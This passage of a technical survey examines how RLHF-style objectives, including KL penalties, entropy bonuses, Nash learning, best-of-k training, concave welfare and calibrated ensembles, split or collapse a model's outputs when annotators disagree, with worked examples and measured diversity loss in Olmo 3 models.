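Allowing the bonus to depend on the response changes only C₂, so a KL penalty reproduces the annotators' split only if its weight is 1 and log π_ref is the same for every response. An entropy bonus is the KL penalty with a uniform distribution in place of the starting model.

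They also offer a version for other choice models, in which an increasing function g(r) replaces e^r. The proof mistakenly treats a multiplicative constant as an additive one. Suppose g(r) = r and two responses have rewards 2 and 1. The target probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, but the regularizer in their theorem simplifies to −π/2, so the optimal policy always gives the first response. The error does not affect the derivation for Bradley–Terry.

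### From the formula to readable text

Regularizing toward the starting model also keeps the output intelligible, which an entropy bonus does not do. Suppose a sensible reply has a reward 20 higher than any string of gibberish. The matching policy then makes it 485 million times more probable than each such string. But almost all of OPT-1.3B's roughly 10^1203 possible responses are gibberish, so together they still get most of the probability.

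Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 100 tokens. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the plain entropy bonus and got a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for KL-regularized training. For Llama-2-7B, the perplexities were 7.15 and 5.48, respectively, but some of its outputs were still broken, including one that kept repeating the word "thank".

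Their remedy is a conditional version that uses the starting model as a filter. The objective averages

r(y) − log π(y), if π_ref(y) is at or above a threshold,

r(y) − log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), if it is below.

The optimal policy provably still matches the reward model among responses above the threshold. The other responses get an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 1.

The thresholds they tested, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, are hard to reconcile with this guarantee. At most three replies to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.3 or more, and an open question will normally have none. The values make more sense as thresholds for single tokens, which is presumably how the training applied them, but the proof concerns whole responses.

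To measure success, they sampled two responses per prompt and computed how the trained model and the reward model each divide the probability between them. The "preference matching divergence" is the average KL divergence between these two divisions. In both headline comparisons, the conditional version did better than standard training:

| Model | τ | Measure | KL penalty | Conditional version |
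|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Matching divergence | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| | | Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| | | Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | Matching divergence | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| | | Average length in tokens | 110 | 229 |
| | | Entropy | 1.85 | 1.71 |

The improvements are 29% and 41%, and the conditional version also had the lower divergence at every other setting tested. The gain varies, though, from 13% for Llama-2-7B at τ = 0.1 to 24% for OPT-1.3B at τ = 1 in those other settings. A divergence of 1.57 is still large, equal to that of a model that puts all its probability on a response to which the reward model gives only 21%.

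The OPT-1.3B result also matches the annotators less closely than it appears to. At τ = 0.1, Xiao and colleagues divide the rewards by 0.1 before using them as the target, which turns an 80/20 preference into one of more than 99.999%. They suggest that the rescaled reward may be closer to the truth, since reward models are imperfect. But they also say that reward models typically overfit, and overfitting exaggerates preferences, so multiplying the rewards by ten would normally make the error worse.

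The method is built on an entropy bonus, yet it lowered entropy, and the models wrote more than twice as much. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method pushes the model towards responses above the threshold. Whatever the cause, bringing a model closer to its reward model on sampled pairs does not necessarily make its output more varied.

### A choice model is not a head count

Matching the Bradley–Terry reward reproduces the annotators' shares when there are two responses, but it may not when there are three. In the population where 45% rank the secular reply A first, 45% the faith-based reply B and 10% the reply C that mentions both, 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer C to A and 55% prefer C to B. Fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to equally common pairs and applying the entropy bonus gives A 33%, B 29% and C 38%, so C becomes the most frequent reply although only 10% of annotators rank it first.

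One could blame the Bradley–Terry assumption, since no set of rewards reproduces these three majorities exactly. But a better model of the comparisons would not solve the problem either. Consider a second invented population:

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0% | 20% |
| A, C, B | 45% | 5% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 20% |
| B, C, A | 45% | 5% |
| C, A, B | 10% | 30% |
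| C, B, A | 0% | 20% |

In the second population, 25% rank A first, 25% rank B first and 50% rank C first. The pairwise shares are the same as in the first population, so no method that uses only those shares can match the first choices of both populations. Raheja and Pochhi report a related result, that recovering different types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses.

An entropy bonus also distorts the split by counting each wording as a separate response. Suppose annotators split 51/49 between a secular answer with ten equally good wordings and a faith-based answer with one. The bonus then gives the secular stance 91% of the output. A KL penalty avoids this because π_ref divides an answer's probability among its wordings, so having more wordings doesn't change the total. The reference policy introduces bias, but it also provides a sensible way to count responses, and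 a method that drops it needs a substitute.

### Separating entropy from cross-entropy

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, keep the reference policy but reduce its influence. The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is large when the policy produces text that π_ref finds improbable. The entropy H(π) is large when the policy spreads its probability widely. In ordinary training, τ multiplies both. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight α and the cross-entropy its own weight β, and they call the method Soft Preference Learning. For two responses, where p(y) is the share of annotators who prefer y, the optimal policy is

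π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p(y)^(1/α).

If α = β = τ, this is the usual optimum, which raises the annotators' shares to the power 1/τ. Slocum and colleagues say that published values of τ are usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is usually between 10 and 100. At τ = 0.1, an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. They also consider a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical methods and 40% use coordinates. At τ = 0.1, a model that initially used both equally often would try coordinates less than 2% of the time, so it would rarely solve the problem if only coordinates work.

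Blaming the KL penalty for amplifying the majority is a little unfair. With a uniform π_ref, a stronger penalty reduces the amplification, and removing the penalty causes complete collapse. But τ controls both how much the penalty sharpens the annotators' split and how much influence the starting model has. A τ near 0.1 sharpens the split, while a τ of 1 does not sharpen it but gives the starting model its full influence.

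Setting α to 1 removes the sharpening, and a small β weakens the starting model's influence. With π_ref at 90/10, annotators at 51/49 and β = 0.1, A's share is 56.5%. That is much closer to 51% than the 90.4% under a KL penalty with τ = 1, but the factor π_ref^β still affects the result. Slocum and colleagues say that α = 1 recovers proportional representation, and they add in a corollary that a prior from the reference policy weights the result. For more than two responses, they assume that preferences follow Plackett–Luce, so the 45/45/10 population is a counterexample to the general claim.

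The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities of each token separately, and a few unlikely tokens can ruin a sentence. Temperature on whole responses preserves their order, so the best one remains the most probable.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public dataset of human preferences with β = 0.1 and raised their method's temperature from 1, which is standard DPO, to 11. Asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. The new method varied the names and family ties, and its stories stayed readable, unlike those from DPO at a token temperature of 1.4. It offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with token temperature on all nine pairs of measures, and beat every sampling method they tried on six.

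On hard grade-school math problems, where the model gets 128 attempts and needs only one correct answer, it did 10% better than DPO. DPO did better on easy and medium problems. The first model's confidence on multiple-choice questions was also more accurate than the DPO model's. These tests measure variety, problem-solving and calibration, so they don't show whether a model's answers split the way the annotators' do on disputed questions.

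They also found that a temperature between standard training and α = 1 gave the best results, and they suggest noise as one reason. The dataset's raters disagree 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this disagreement is random. If so, exaggerating the majority preference somewhat corrects errors that a policy matching the recorded split would reproduce.

### Whether to blame the penalty or the target

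GX-Chen and colleagues dispute many researchers' view that the direction of the KL divergence causes collapse. Minimizing KL(π‖p) for some target p, known as reverse KL, is said to settle on one peak of the target and ignore the others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still gives this explanation. Penalized training does minimize a reverse KL, from the policy to the optimal mixture π_τ, but a sufficiently flexible model can reach π_τ, where the divergence is zero in either direction. A policy that reaches π_τ has one peak only if π_τ does.

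In their example, which uses values on the scale of common settings, two responses have equal probability under π_ref. A reward gap of 0.1 and a τ of 0.001 then make the better response about 10⁴³ times more probable. An entropy bonus with the same small weight has the same effect. This limits Xiao and colleagues' remedy, which requires a weight of 1 and rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale.

The direction of the KL divergence can still matter when the model can't represent π_τ. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies that the model can represent. The one with the higher reward is closer to π_τ in reverse KL whenever its reward advantage, divided by τ, exceeds its extra divergence from π_ref. At τ = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.01 offsets one nat of extra divergence. Training then favors a narrow policy with a slightly higher reward over a broad one that looks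 more like π_τ.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward and argues that the usual explanations, weak regularization and too little exploration, are incomplete. This fits the linearity argument for the unregularized optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that π_τ has the desired shape. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response and picks one good response z as an anchor, normally the one that π_ref finds most probable. Every good response y then gets the reward

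r(z) + τ·( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).

Substituting this reward into the formula for π_τ cancels the factor π_ref(y), so all good responses become equally probable. Responses below the threshold keep their old rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues report higher quality and more diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

For problems with checkable answers, *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a KL penalty that constrains changes only among the correct answers. Entropy falls whenever a model stops giving wrong answers, and that shouldn't count as lost diversity. The penalty lets accuracy rise more freely while largely keeping the starting model's variety of correct answers.

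The table compares the remedies for two replies. All rows use Bradley–Terry rewards, and MARA's threshold admits both replies.

| Method | A's share: π_ref 90/10, 51% prefer A | A's share: π_ref 50/50, 80% prefer A | A's share: π_ref 90/10, 20% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, τ = 1 | 90.4% | 80% | 69% |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | 93.1% | 99.9999% | 0.0009% |
| Slocum and colleagues, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 56.5% | 80% | 24% |
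| Entropy bonus with weight 1 | 51% | 80% | 20% |
| MARA | 50% | 50% | 50% |

MARA's equal shares suit someone searching for many good solutions. They suit a divided public only when opinion is close to even, because a reply that 20% of annotators prefer gets half the output. But the same algebra can produce any proportions. If t(y) is the share a developer wants for each response, the reward τ·(log t(y) − log π_ref(y)) makes t the optimal policy. To reproduce the annotators' first choices, a developer would have to know what share of annotators ranks each response first, and pairwise comparisons don't determine those shares when there are three or more responses.

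## Training objectives whose optimum stays mixed

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus avoid collapse by adding a term that isn't linear in the policy. A developer can also change what the win rate measures by letting the opponent adapt, judging several sampled replies together, or computing the expected win rate separately for each group of annotators. Some of these changes keep the 49% minority's reply in the optimum, while others only change which reply gets all the probability.

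### An opponent that adapts

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos and colleagues drop the fixed opponent μ. The policy π competes with a second policy π′, and its win rate is

P(π≻π′) = Σ π(y) p(y≻y′) π′(y′), summed over all y and y′.

The training objective is to find the policy with the highest win rate against the opponent that beats it most often. No policy can guarantee a win rate above ½, because the opponent could copy it, but there is always a policy that guarantees ½. In practice, the model approaches this equilibrium policy through self-play, competing against versions of itself.

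Let a and b be the probabilities with which π and π′ give the secular reply A, which 51% of annotators prefer. Then

P(π≻π′) = ½ + 0.01(a − b).

The worst opponent always gives A, and against it π's win rate is ½ − 0.01(1 − a). Only a = 1 guarantees ½, so the equilibrium policy always gives A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point for a lead of any size. Both unregularized RLHF and Nash learning always give the response the majority prefers, and they switch entirely to the other response when the majority's preference flips.

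The same happens with more responses if one of them is a Condorcet winner. A policy that always gives the Condorcet winner beats, on average, every policy that sometimes gives anything else. Nash learning can still change which response the policy collapses to. In the population where 51% rank the replies A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A, it leads to the Condorcet winner, A, instead of the Borda-optimal B.

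Nash learning usually includes a KL penalty for both players, which makes the equilibrium unique. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) shows that, with this penalty, the best reply to an opponent is π_ref tilted exponentially by the scores against that opponent. With two responses, the gap between the scores is p − ½ whatever the opponent does, so at any τ the regularized equilibrium is the same policy that the ordinary win-rate objective gives. For example, A's share at τ = 0.01 with a uniform π_ref is still 73.1%.

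### Mixing that comes from cycles

Without a penalty, Nash learning mixes responses when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each response loses to one of the others two thirds of the time, and the only policy that guarantees a win rate of ½ gives each response a third of the time. Voting theorists call such a distribution a maximal lottery.

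Here the shares match the annotators' first choices, but only because of the symmetry. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the majority's lead in the comparison between the other two. Take this invented population:

| Ranking | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 36% |
| B, C, A | 31% |
| C, A, B | 23% |
| B, A, C | 10% |

Among annotators, 59% prefer A to B, 77% prefer B to C and 54% prefer C to A. These majorities exceed one half by 0.09, 0.27 and 0.04, so the equilibrium probabilities are 67.5% for A, 10% for B and 22.5% for C. But the largest share of annotators, 41%, rank B first.

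If the 10% of people who rank B, A, C move A to the top, A becomes more popular, but its probability falls from 67.5% to 54% because A's larger lead over B raises C's probability. Kim and colleagues list this as a failure of monotonicity, the requirement that a response never loses probability when people rank it higher. The mixture can also vanish suddenly. If the percentage of people preferring C to A fell from 54% to just under 50%, A would become the Condorcet winner and get all the probability.

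The mixture in Nash learning therefore reflects a conflict between majorities, and the probability it gives a response is a poor guide to how many people favour that response. The mixture also doesn't depend on how much the people in a majority care. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the equilibrium stays the same if indifferent annotators choose at random. The equilibrium is determined by the gap in vote share between each pair of responses, and random choices leave that gap unchanged because they split evenly between the two.

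Nash learning fixes one fault of the Borda rule, its sensitivity to exact duplicates. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that exact duplicates don't affect maximal lotteries. In the four-response example, adding a copy of response 2 changed the Borda-optimal response from 4 to 1, but Nash learning would keep giving response 4. Near-duplicates can still affect the lottery, however close they are to the original.

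Nash learning also protects average utility better than the Borda rule. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz et al., 2025) proves that it attains the smallest worst-case loss possible with one anonymous comparison per annotator, a ratio of about η/2, where η is the reliability of annotators' choices. Without a penalty, its advantage is modest, because *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) has since lowered the upper bound for Borda from a multiple of η² to about η, roughly twice the ratio for Nash learning.

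The difference between Nash learning and RLHF is much larger under a KL constraint. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy within the same divergence limit, for any reference policy and any limit, while the corresponding ratio for RLHF, which follows the Borda rule, can grow exponentially with η. These are worst-case results about average utility, and a policy that always gives A when preferences split 51/49 is compatible with them.

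### Judging several draws

An objective that shows each person several draws rewards variety directly. The earlier example with two draws had the proportional policy as its optimum. In general, suppose the model draws k replies and each person is satisfied if at least one is the reply they prefer. If the policy gives A with probability q, the share of satisfied people is

p·[1 − (1 − q)^k] + (1 − p)·[1 − q^k].

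Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal odds for k of at least 2:

q/(1 − q) = ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/(k−1)).

At k = 1 the expression is linear in q and the optimum collapses.

| Share who prefer A | Optimal share of A, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100% | 51% | 50.5% | 50.3% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 75% | 63.4% |

More draws make the best policy more even, because the popular reply becomes almost certain to appear at least once and extra probability then helps more on the other reply. If people's preferences split 75/25 between two replies, the best policy satisfies 75% of people with one draw, 81% with two and 90% with three.

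The proportional result at k = 2 depends on there being only two replies. Consider the population in which 45% rank the secular reply A first, 45% the faith-based reply B, and 10% the reply C that mentions both. If only their favourite reply satisfies people, the best policy for two or three draws splits its output between A and B and never gives C. C appears from k = 4, where the optimal shares are about 45%, 45% and 10%. So judging several draws prevents collapse to one reply, but the policy can still never give a small group its favourite.

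The result also depends on letting each person pick their own best draw. The max@k objective instead takes the highest of k scores on one shared scale, such as the Borda score. That highest score can never exceed w*, and a policy reaches w* for certain only if it always gives a top-scoring response. Without a KL penalty, max@k therefore collapses for every k, just as win rate does. However, the expected loss from not collapsing shrinks as k grows. If A has probability q, the loss is the score gap times (1 − q)^k, which at q = 90% and k = 4 is a ten-thousandth of the gap.

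### Best-of-k training with a KL penalty

This small disadvantage matters once the objective includes a penalty. Matrenok and colleagues derive the optimal policy for such objectives combined with a KL penalty. They mainly apply this to training on problems with checkable answers, where ordinary reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on solutions the model already finds easily, which they call sharpening. When answers are either right or wrong, the objective is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

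Their optimal policy has the familiar form, π_ref tilted exponentially by the reward, but the regularization strength now depends on the prompt:

effective τ = τ / ( k(1 − P)^(k−1) ),

where P is the optimal policy's own probability of success. If P₀ is the starting model's success rate, P is the only solution of

k(1 − P)^(k−1) = τ · log( P(1 − P₀) / (P₀(1 − P)) ).

The table gives the solutions at τ = 0.5.

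| Starting success rate | After training with k = 1 | After training with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 34% |
| 50% | 88% | 61% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% |

With k = 4, training pushes harder on difficult problems and changes little on easy ones. All correct answers to a problem have the same reward, so they keep the relative proportions they had under π_ref. The objective preserves variety by stopping early on easy problems, but it does not reward variety directly.

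For win rates, the solution is explicit. Assume, as the best-of-n curves do, that scores vary continuously and nobody disputes the ranking. Relative to π_ref, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each reply by

C + z^k/τ,

where z is the share of the trained policy's own output that ranks below that reply, and the constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1. At τ = 0.1, the worst replies keep about 0.05% of their original frequency when k = 1 and 51% when k = 4, while the best replies become roughly ten times as frequent in both cases. The policy for k = 4 moves 0.40 nats from π_ref instead of 1.30. Its win rate is 0.70 on a single draw instead of 0.90, but 0.95 on the best of four draws, compared with 0.975.

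The effect on the 51/49 case is similar. With a uniform π_ref and τ = 0.01, replacing the Borda score with the best of four scores lowers A's share from 73.1% to 57.6%. At τ = 0.001, it lowers A's share from 99.995% to 71.5%. The faith-based reply keeps much more probability, but A's share still depends on τ and π_ref, and it approaches 100% as τ goes to zero.

Matrenok and colleagues use these formulas in a training method called KAPPO. For every problem, the method first samples a fixed set of answers from the starting model, estimates that model's success rate, and uses the formula to rescale the reward or the penalty. An existing algorithm can then train with one new answer per problem, whereas earlier methods needed at least k.

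They tested the method on two models with 7 and 4 billion parameters, using competition mathematics problems from 2026, which are newer than either model. Training with k = 1 gave most of its improvement when the model had only a few attempts. Compared with k = 1, a larger k usually improved results less with few attempts but more with many. Results on programming problems, scored by the fraction of tests passed, followed the same pattern. KAPPO performed about as well as a dedicated method that trains on k answers at a time, and its initial sampling added at most 5% to the training time.

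These experiments support the claim that k controls sharpening. Even without a KL penalty, a setting the theory doesn't cover, k had the predicted effect. This doesn't contradict the collapse result, because a finite training run may not reach the optimum. No annotators disagreed in these tasks, so the results don't show how the method would behave when people disagree.

### Concave welfare

A different approach scores what each person can expect from the policy and applies a concave function, one with diminishing returns, before averaging. With a logarithm, the 51/49 objective is

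0.51 · log q + 0.49 · log(1 − q).

Its derivative is 0.51/q − 0.49/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.51. In effect, A receives a reward of 0.51/q and B a reward of 0.49/(1 − q). This prevents collapse because a reply's reward grows without limit as it becomes rare. At the proportional policy the two rewards are equal, so the policy stays there.

The choice of function determines each response's share. Replacing the logarithm with a square root squares the annotators' odds, so A gets 52% when they split 51/49 and 90% when they split 75/25. A function that curves more sharply than the logarithm makes the policy more even than the annotators' split. The logarithm reproduces the split exactly, and does so for any number of responses if people value only their favourite.

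Concave welfare can favour a single response if people also value their second choice. In the 45/45/10 population, suppose a first choice is worth 1, a second choice ½ and a last choice 0. If a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the camps that favour A and B expect a + c/2 and b + c/2. These values sum to 1, so their product is largest when both are ½. Always giving C achieves this and is the only policy that gives the remaining 10% their full value of 1, so it is the optimum. This collapse seems harmless, since nobody ranks C last. Concave welfare spreads probability when no single reply serves everyone reasonably well.

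The data are difficult to collect because the objective depends on how much each person values each response. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough. Halpern and colleagues describe two other sources of information in their survey. Under suitable conditions, asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals nearly everything about a population's preferences, and the time people take to answer gives information about how strongly they feel.

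### Retraining on different people's choices

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by earlier versions and selected by people or reward models. If the same reward function is always used for selection, repeated rounds concentrate the model on the outputs that function scores highest. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when selection switches at random between two reward functions.

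In each round, the model draws K candidates. With probability p the first reward function selects one of them, and otherwise the second does, choosing each candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The next model imitates the selected outputs exactly. For large K, a round multiplies the probability of each output x by

p · e^(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − p) · e^(r₂(x))/Z₂,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of the two exponentials. Falahati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, probability drains away from outputs that neither function rates highly, and the rest settles into a mixture. The first function's favourites end up with a share close to p if each function strongly dislikes the other's favourites. In the limiting case, the mixture is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, the same kind of compromise that the logarithm produces.

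How close the share comes to p depends on what they call leakage, the extent to which each function also rewards the other's favourites. Leakage shrinks as the preferences of the two groups get stronger. With just two replies, one can solve for the result. If each person values their preferred reply by g more than the other, A's final share is

½ + (p − ½) · (1 + e^(−g))/(1 − e^(−g)),

or 100% if the formula exceeds 1. At p = 51%, this gives 51.1% for g = 3, 52.2% for g = 1 and 70% for g = 0.1. Below g = 0.04, A takes everything. At that value a person picks their own favourite only 51% of the time. So the loop keeps the minority's reply when the two camps hold firm views and drops it when people are nearly indifferent, a distinction that pairwise shares alone can't make.

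If people have firm preferences, the response a minority prefers survives only if the minority's share is above 1/K. Suppose B has become rare, with a share b. About K·b of the candidate sets contain B, and the minority, a share 1 − p of selectors, picks it whenever it appears. B's new share is therefore about (1 − p)·K·b, which is larger than b only if (1 − p)·K is greater than 1. A 10% minority needs more than ten candidates per round. With pairs, the usual form of preference data, K is 2 and the minority's response never survives. One round of such training is the supervised fine-tuning that Zhang and Ranganath criticized for falling short of the maximum win rate, and repeated rounds reach that maximum. At 51/49, A takes about 230 rounds to go from 50% to 99%.

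Falahati and colleagues illustrate their theory on artificial data with two clusters of points. Training with a single reward function drives the model into one cluster, while alternating between reward functions preserves both. The analysis assumes that each round of training is exact, which is less realistic for a language model than for this example.

### Proportional shares from pairwise data

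Kim and colleagues first specify what a policy should guarantee, then look for a method that meets those guarantees. They group annotators by their first choice and state two new axioms.

- **Population-proportional alignment.** Each response's probability must be at least some positive fraction α of the share of annotators who rank it first. If α is 1, the policy matches those shares exactly.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group that misreports its rankings can raise its favourite's probability only up to a limit that increases with the group's size. It can reach 100% only if it makes up the whole population.

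Unregularized RLHF and Nash learning violate even the weakest forms of both axioms. The second axiom rules out the misreporting in the earlier example, where a 51% majority raised A from 0 to 100% by claiming to rank B last.

Picking an annotator at random and giving their favourite response fully satisfies both axioms. Voting theorists call this rule random dictatorship, and the resulting distribution over responses is the proportional policy. But computing this policy requires knowing annotators' first choices, which pairwise shares don't determine.

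Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of first-choice shares that the pairwise data allow, without labels for which group each annotator belongs to. A response's first-choice share can't exceed its lowest pairwise share, because everyone who ranks it first also prefers it to each rival. In the 45/45/10 population, these upper limits are 45% for A, 45% for B and 55% for C. Dividing the output in proportion to them is a simple rule that satisfies the first axiom. It gives A and B 31% each and C 38%, so each group's favourite gets an output share at least 69% as large as the group's share of the population, whatever the true first choices are. With two responses, the upper limits equal the exact first-choice shares, so a 51/49 split among annotators gives output shares of 51% and 49%.

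C gets nearly four times its true share because the data are consistent with half the population ranking it first, and an axiom that sets only a minimum allows this. For developers who would rather follow majorities, Kim and colleagues propose a softmax relaxation that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner. Taken all the way, it collapses the 51/49 case to a single response again.

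### Calibrated ensembles

Another option is to train several models and produce the mixture by picking one at random. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a weighted set of reward functions. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. They measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares.

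In the 51/49 case, a single deterministic reward function has to prefer either A or B, so its error is at least 0.49², or about 0.24. Two functions, one preferring A with weight 0.51 and the other preferring B with weight 0.49, have no error. The policy trained on each function may collapse to a single response, but choosing a policy at random by weight for each request gives A 51% of the time and B 49%.

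Small ensembles are enough in principle. Using the preferences of N randomly chosen annotators as reward functions gives an expected squared error of at most 1/(4N), so 25 functions keep it to at most 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. Halpern and colleagues instead add one reward model at a time, training each on the error that remains. In their experiments, these ensembles had lower calibration error than the best possible single deterministic reward.

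The method needs the fraction of annotators who prefer each response, but not the annotators' identities. With only a few annotators per pair, the observed fraction is noisy, which inflates the measured error. With a 51/49 preference split and three annotators, even a perfect ensemble has a measured error of about 0.083. This extra error is the same for every ensemble, so comparisons between ensembles remain fair on average.

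They also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration. They count a function as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with annotators exceeds some multiple (two or more) of the best function's rate, plus a margin. The guarantee offers the least protection where opinion is split almost evenly, because the best function already disagrees nearly half the time and hardly any function can qualify as an outlier.

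Calibration doesn't determine first choices either. The two invented populations from the earlier discussion of choice models have the same pairwise shares, even though 10% of one and 50% of the other rank C first. An ensemble that copies either population is therefore perfectly calibrated for both. The table shows what each method produces for the 45/45/10 population and how much win rate it loses against a uniform μ.

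| Method | A | B | C | Win rate | Information about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum win rate, or Nash learning | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.533 | Pairwise shares |
| Proportional to the ceilings | 31% | 31% | 38% | 0.502 | Pairwise shares |
| Calibrated ensemble, copying this population | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.488 | Pairwise shares |
| Calibrated ensemble, copying the other population | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.508 | Pairwise shares |
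| Logarithmic welfare, if only favourites count | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.488 | First choices |

The largest loss is 0.045. With two responses, all the proportional methods have the same small loss as the proportional policy.

However, win rate may understate how poorly a proportional policy serves people. Alipour and Goyal prove that the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and that of random dictatorship grows in proportion to the number of responses. Suppose 99 responses are each worth 1 to a different 1/99 of the population and nothing to anyone else, and one compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. If people always pick their favourite, the proportional policy never produces the compromise and is worth about 0.01 to the average person, whereas always giving the compromise would be worth 0.99.

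## Loss of diversity measured in trained models

The theory describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to the end. Real training stops earlier, and a chatbot goes through several kinds of training, only some of which maximize anything like a win rate. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much variety a finished model has lost and which step removed it.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, credit Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) with showing that RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the same experiments found this effect for summarization but no meaningful difference for instruction following. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) later found highly uniform output in models of many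 families and sizes, which suggests that no single developer's training recipe is the cause.

Uniformity of opinion differs from uniformity of text. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) lists *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) among the studies showing that trained models settle on particular opinions or values and that prompts often fail to shift them to different ones.

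### Wording, meaning and stance

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, saved at different points in training. Each had 7 billion parameters and was tested on 15 tasks, from summarization and programming to fiction and contested questions. All 13 descend from one base model, which has only learned to predict text. The Think line was trained first to imitate the written-out reasoning of two teacher models, then with DPO on preference pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Instruct line went through the same three stages with different data, including text from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero line went through only the reinforcement learning stage.

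The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt. They measured variety of wording by counting distinct short word sequences. To measure variety of meaning, they converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and averaged the distances between responses. They used the same similarities to compute the Vendi score, the effective number of different responses, which is 1 if all 16 are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. They also used a classifier to detect whether one response contradicted another.

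The trained models' responses varied much less in meaning than the base model's, but not less in wording. The average distance between embeddings fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The word-sequence score stayed level or rose. In fiction, Think told much the same story in more varied words, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20 and the word-sequence score rising from 0.23 to 0.80.

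Embeddings are still a rough guide to opinion. Sixteen secular replies to the grieving user, each worded differently, would look varied by their word sequences and fairly uniform by their embeddings. But a secular and a faith-based reply are both short condolences, so their embeddings may be close too, and losing one of the two perspectives could barely change the measured diversity. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect narrowing but can't determine which perspectives were lost.

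On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of the base model's semantic variety, yet a classifier still found more contradiction than agreement among its answers. The Instruct model's answers agreed with one another more than they disagreed. The Think model's answers may express several stances in similar language, or they may just be incoherent, and these measures can't distinguish the two.

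### Which stage narrows the output

The table shows the change in semantic variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity in both lines came from supervised fine-tuning, which does not use win rate. The model learns to imitate example responses, so at best it reproduces their distribution. Think's examples came from two teachers, so that distribution was already narrow. One of the teachers, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning, and some of the narrowing may have happened during that training and passed to Olmo through the data.

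Instruct's supervised stage started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, probably because its examples came from more sources. Supervised training can therefore narrow or widen a model's range of responses, depending on the examples. Karouzos and colleagues present the link between variety and the number of sources as an association, since the Think and Instruct lines also differ in other ways and Instruct starts from Think.

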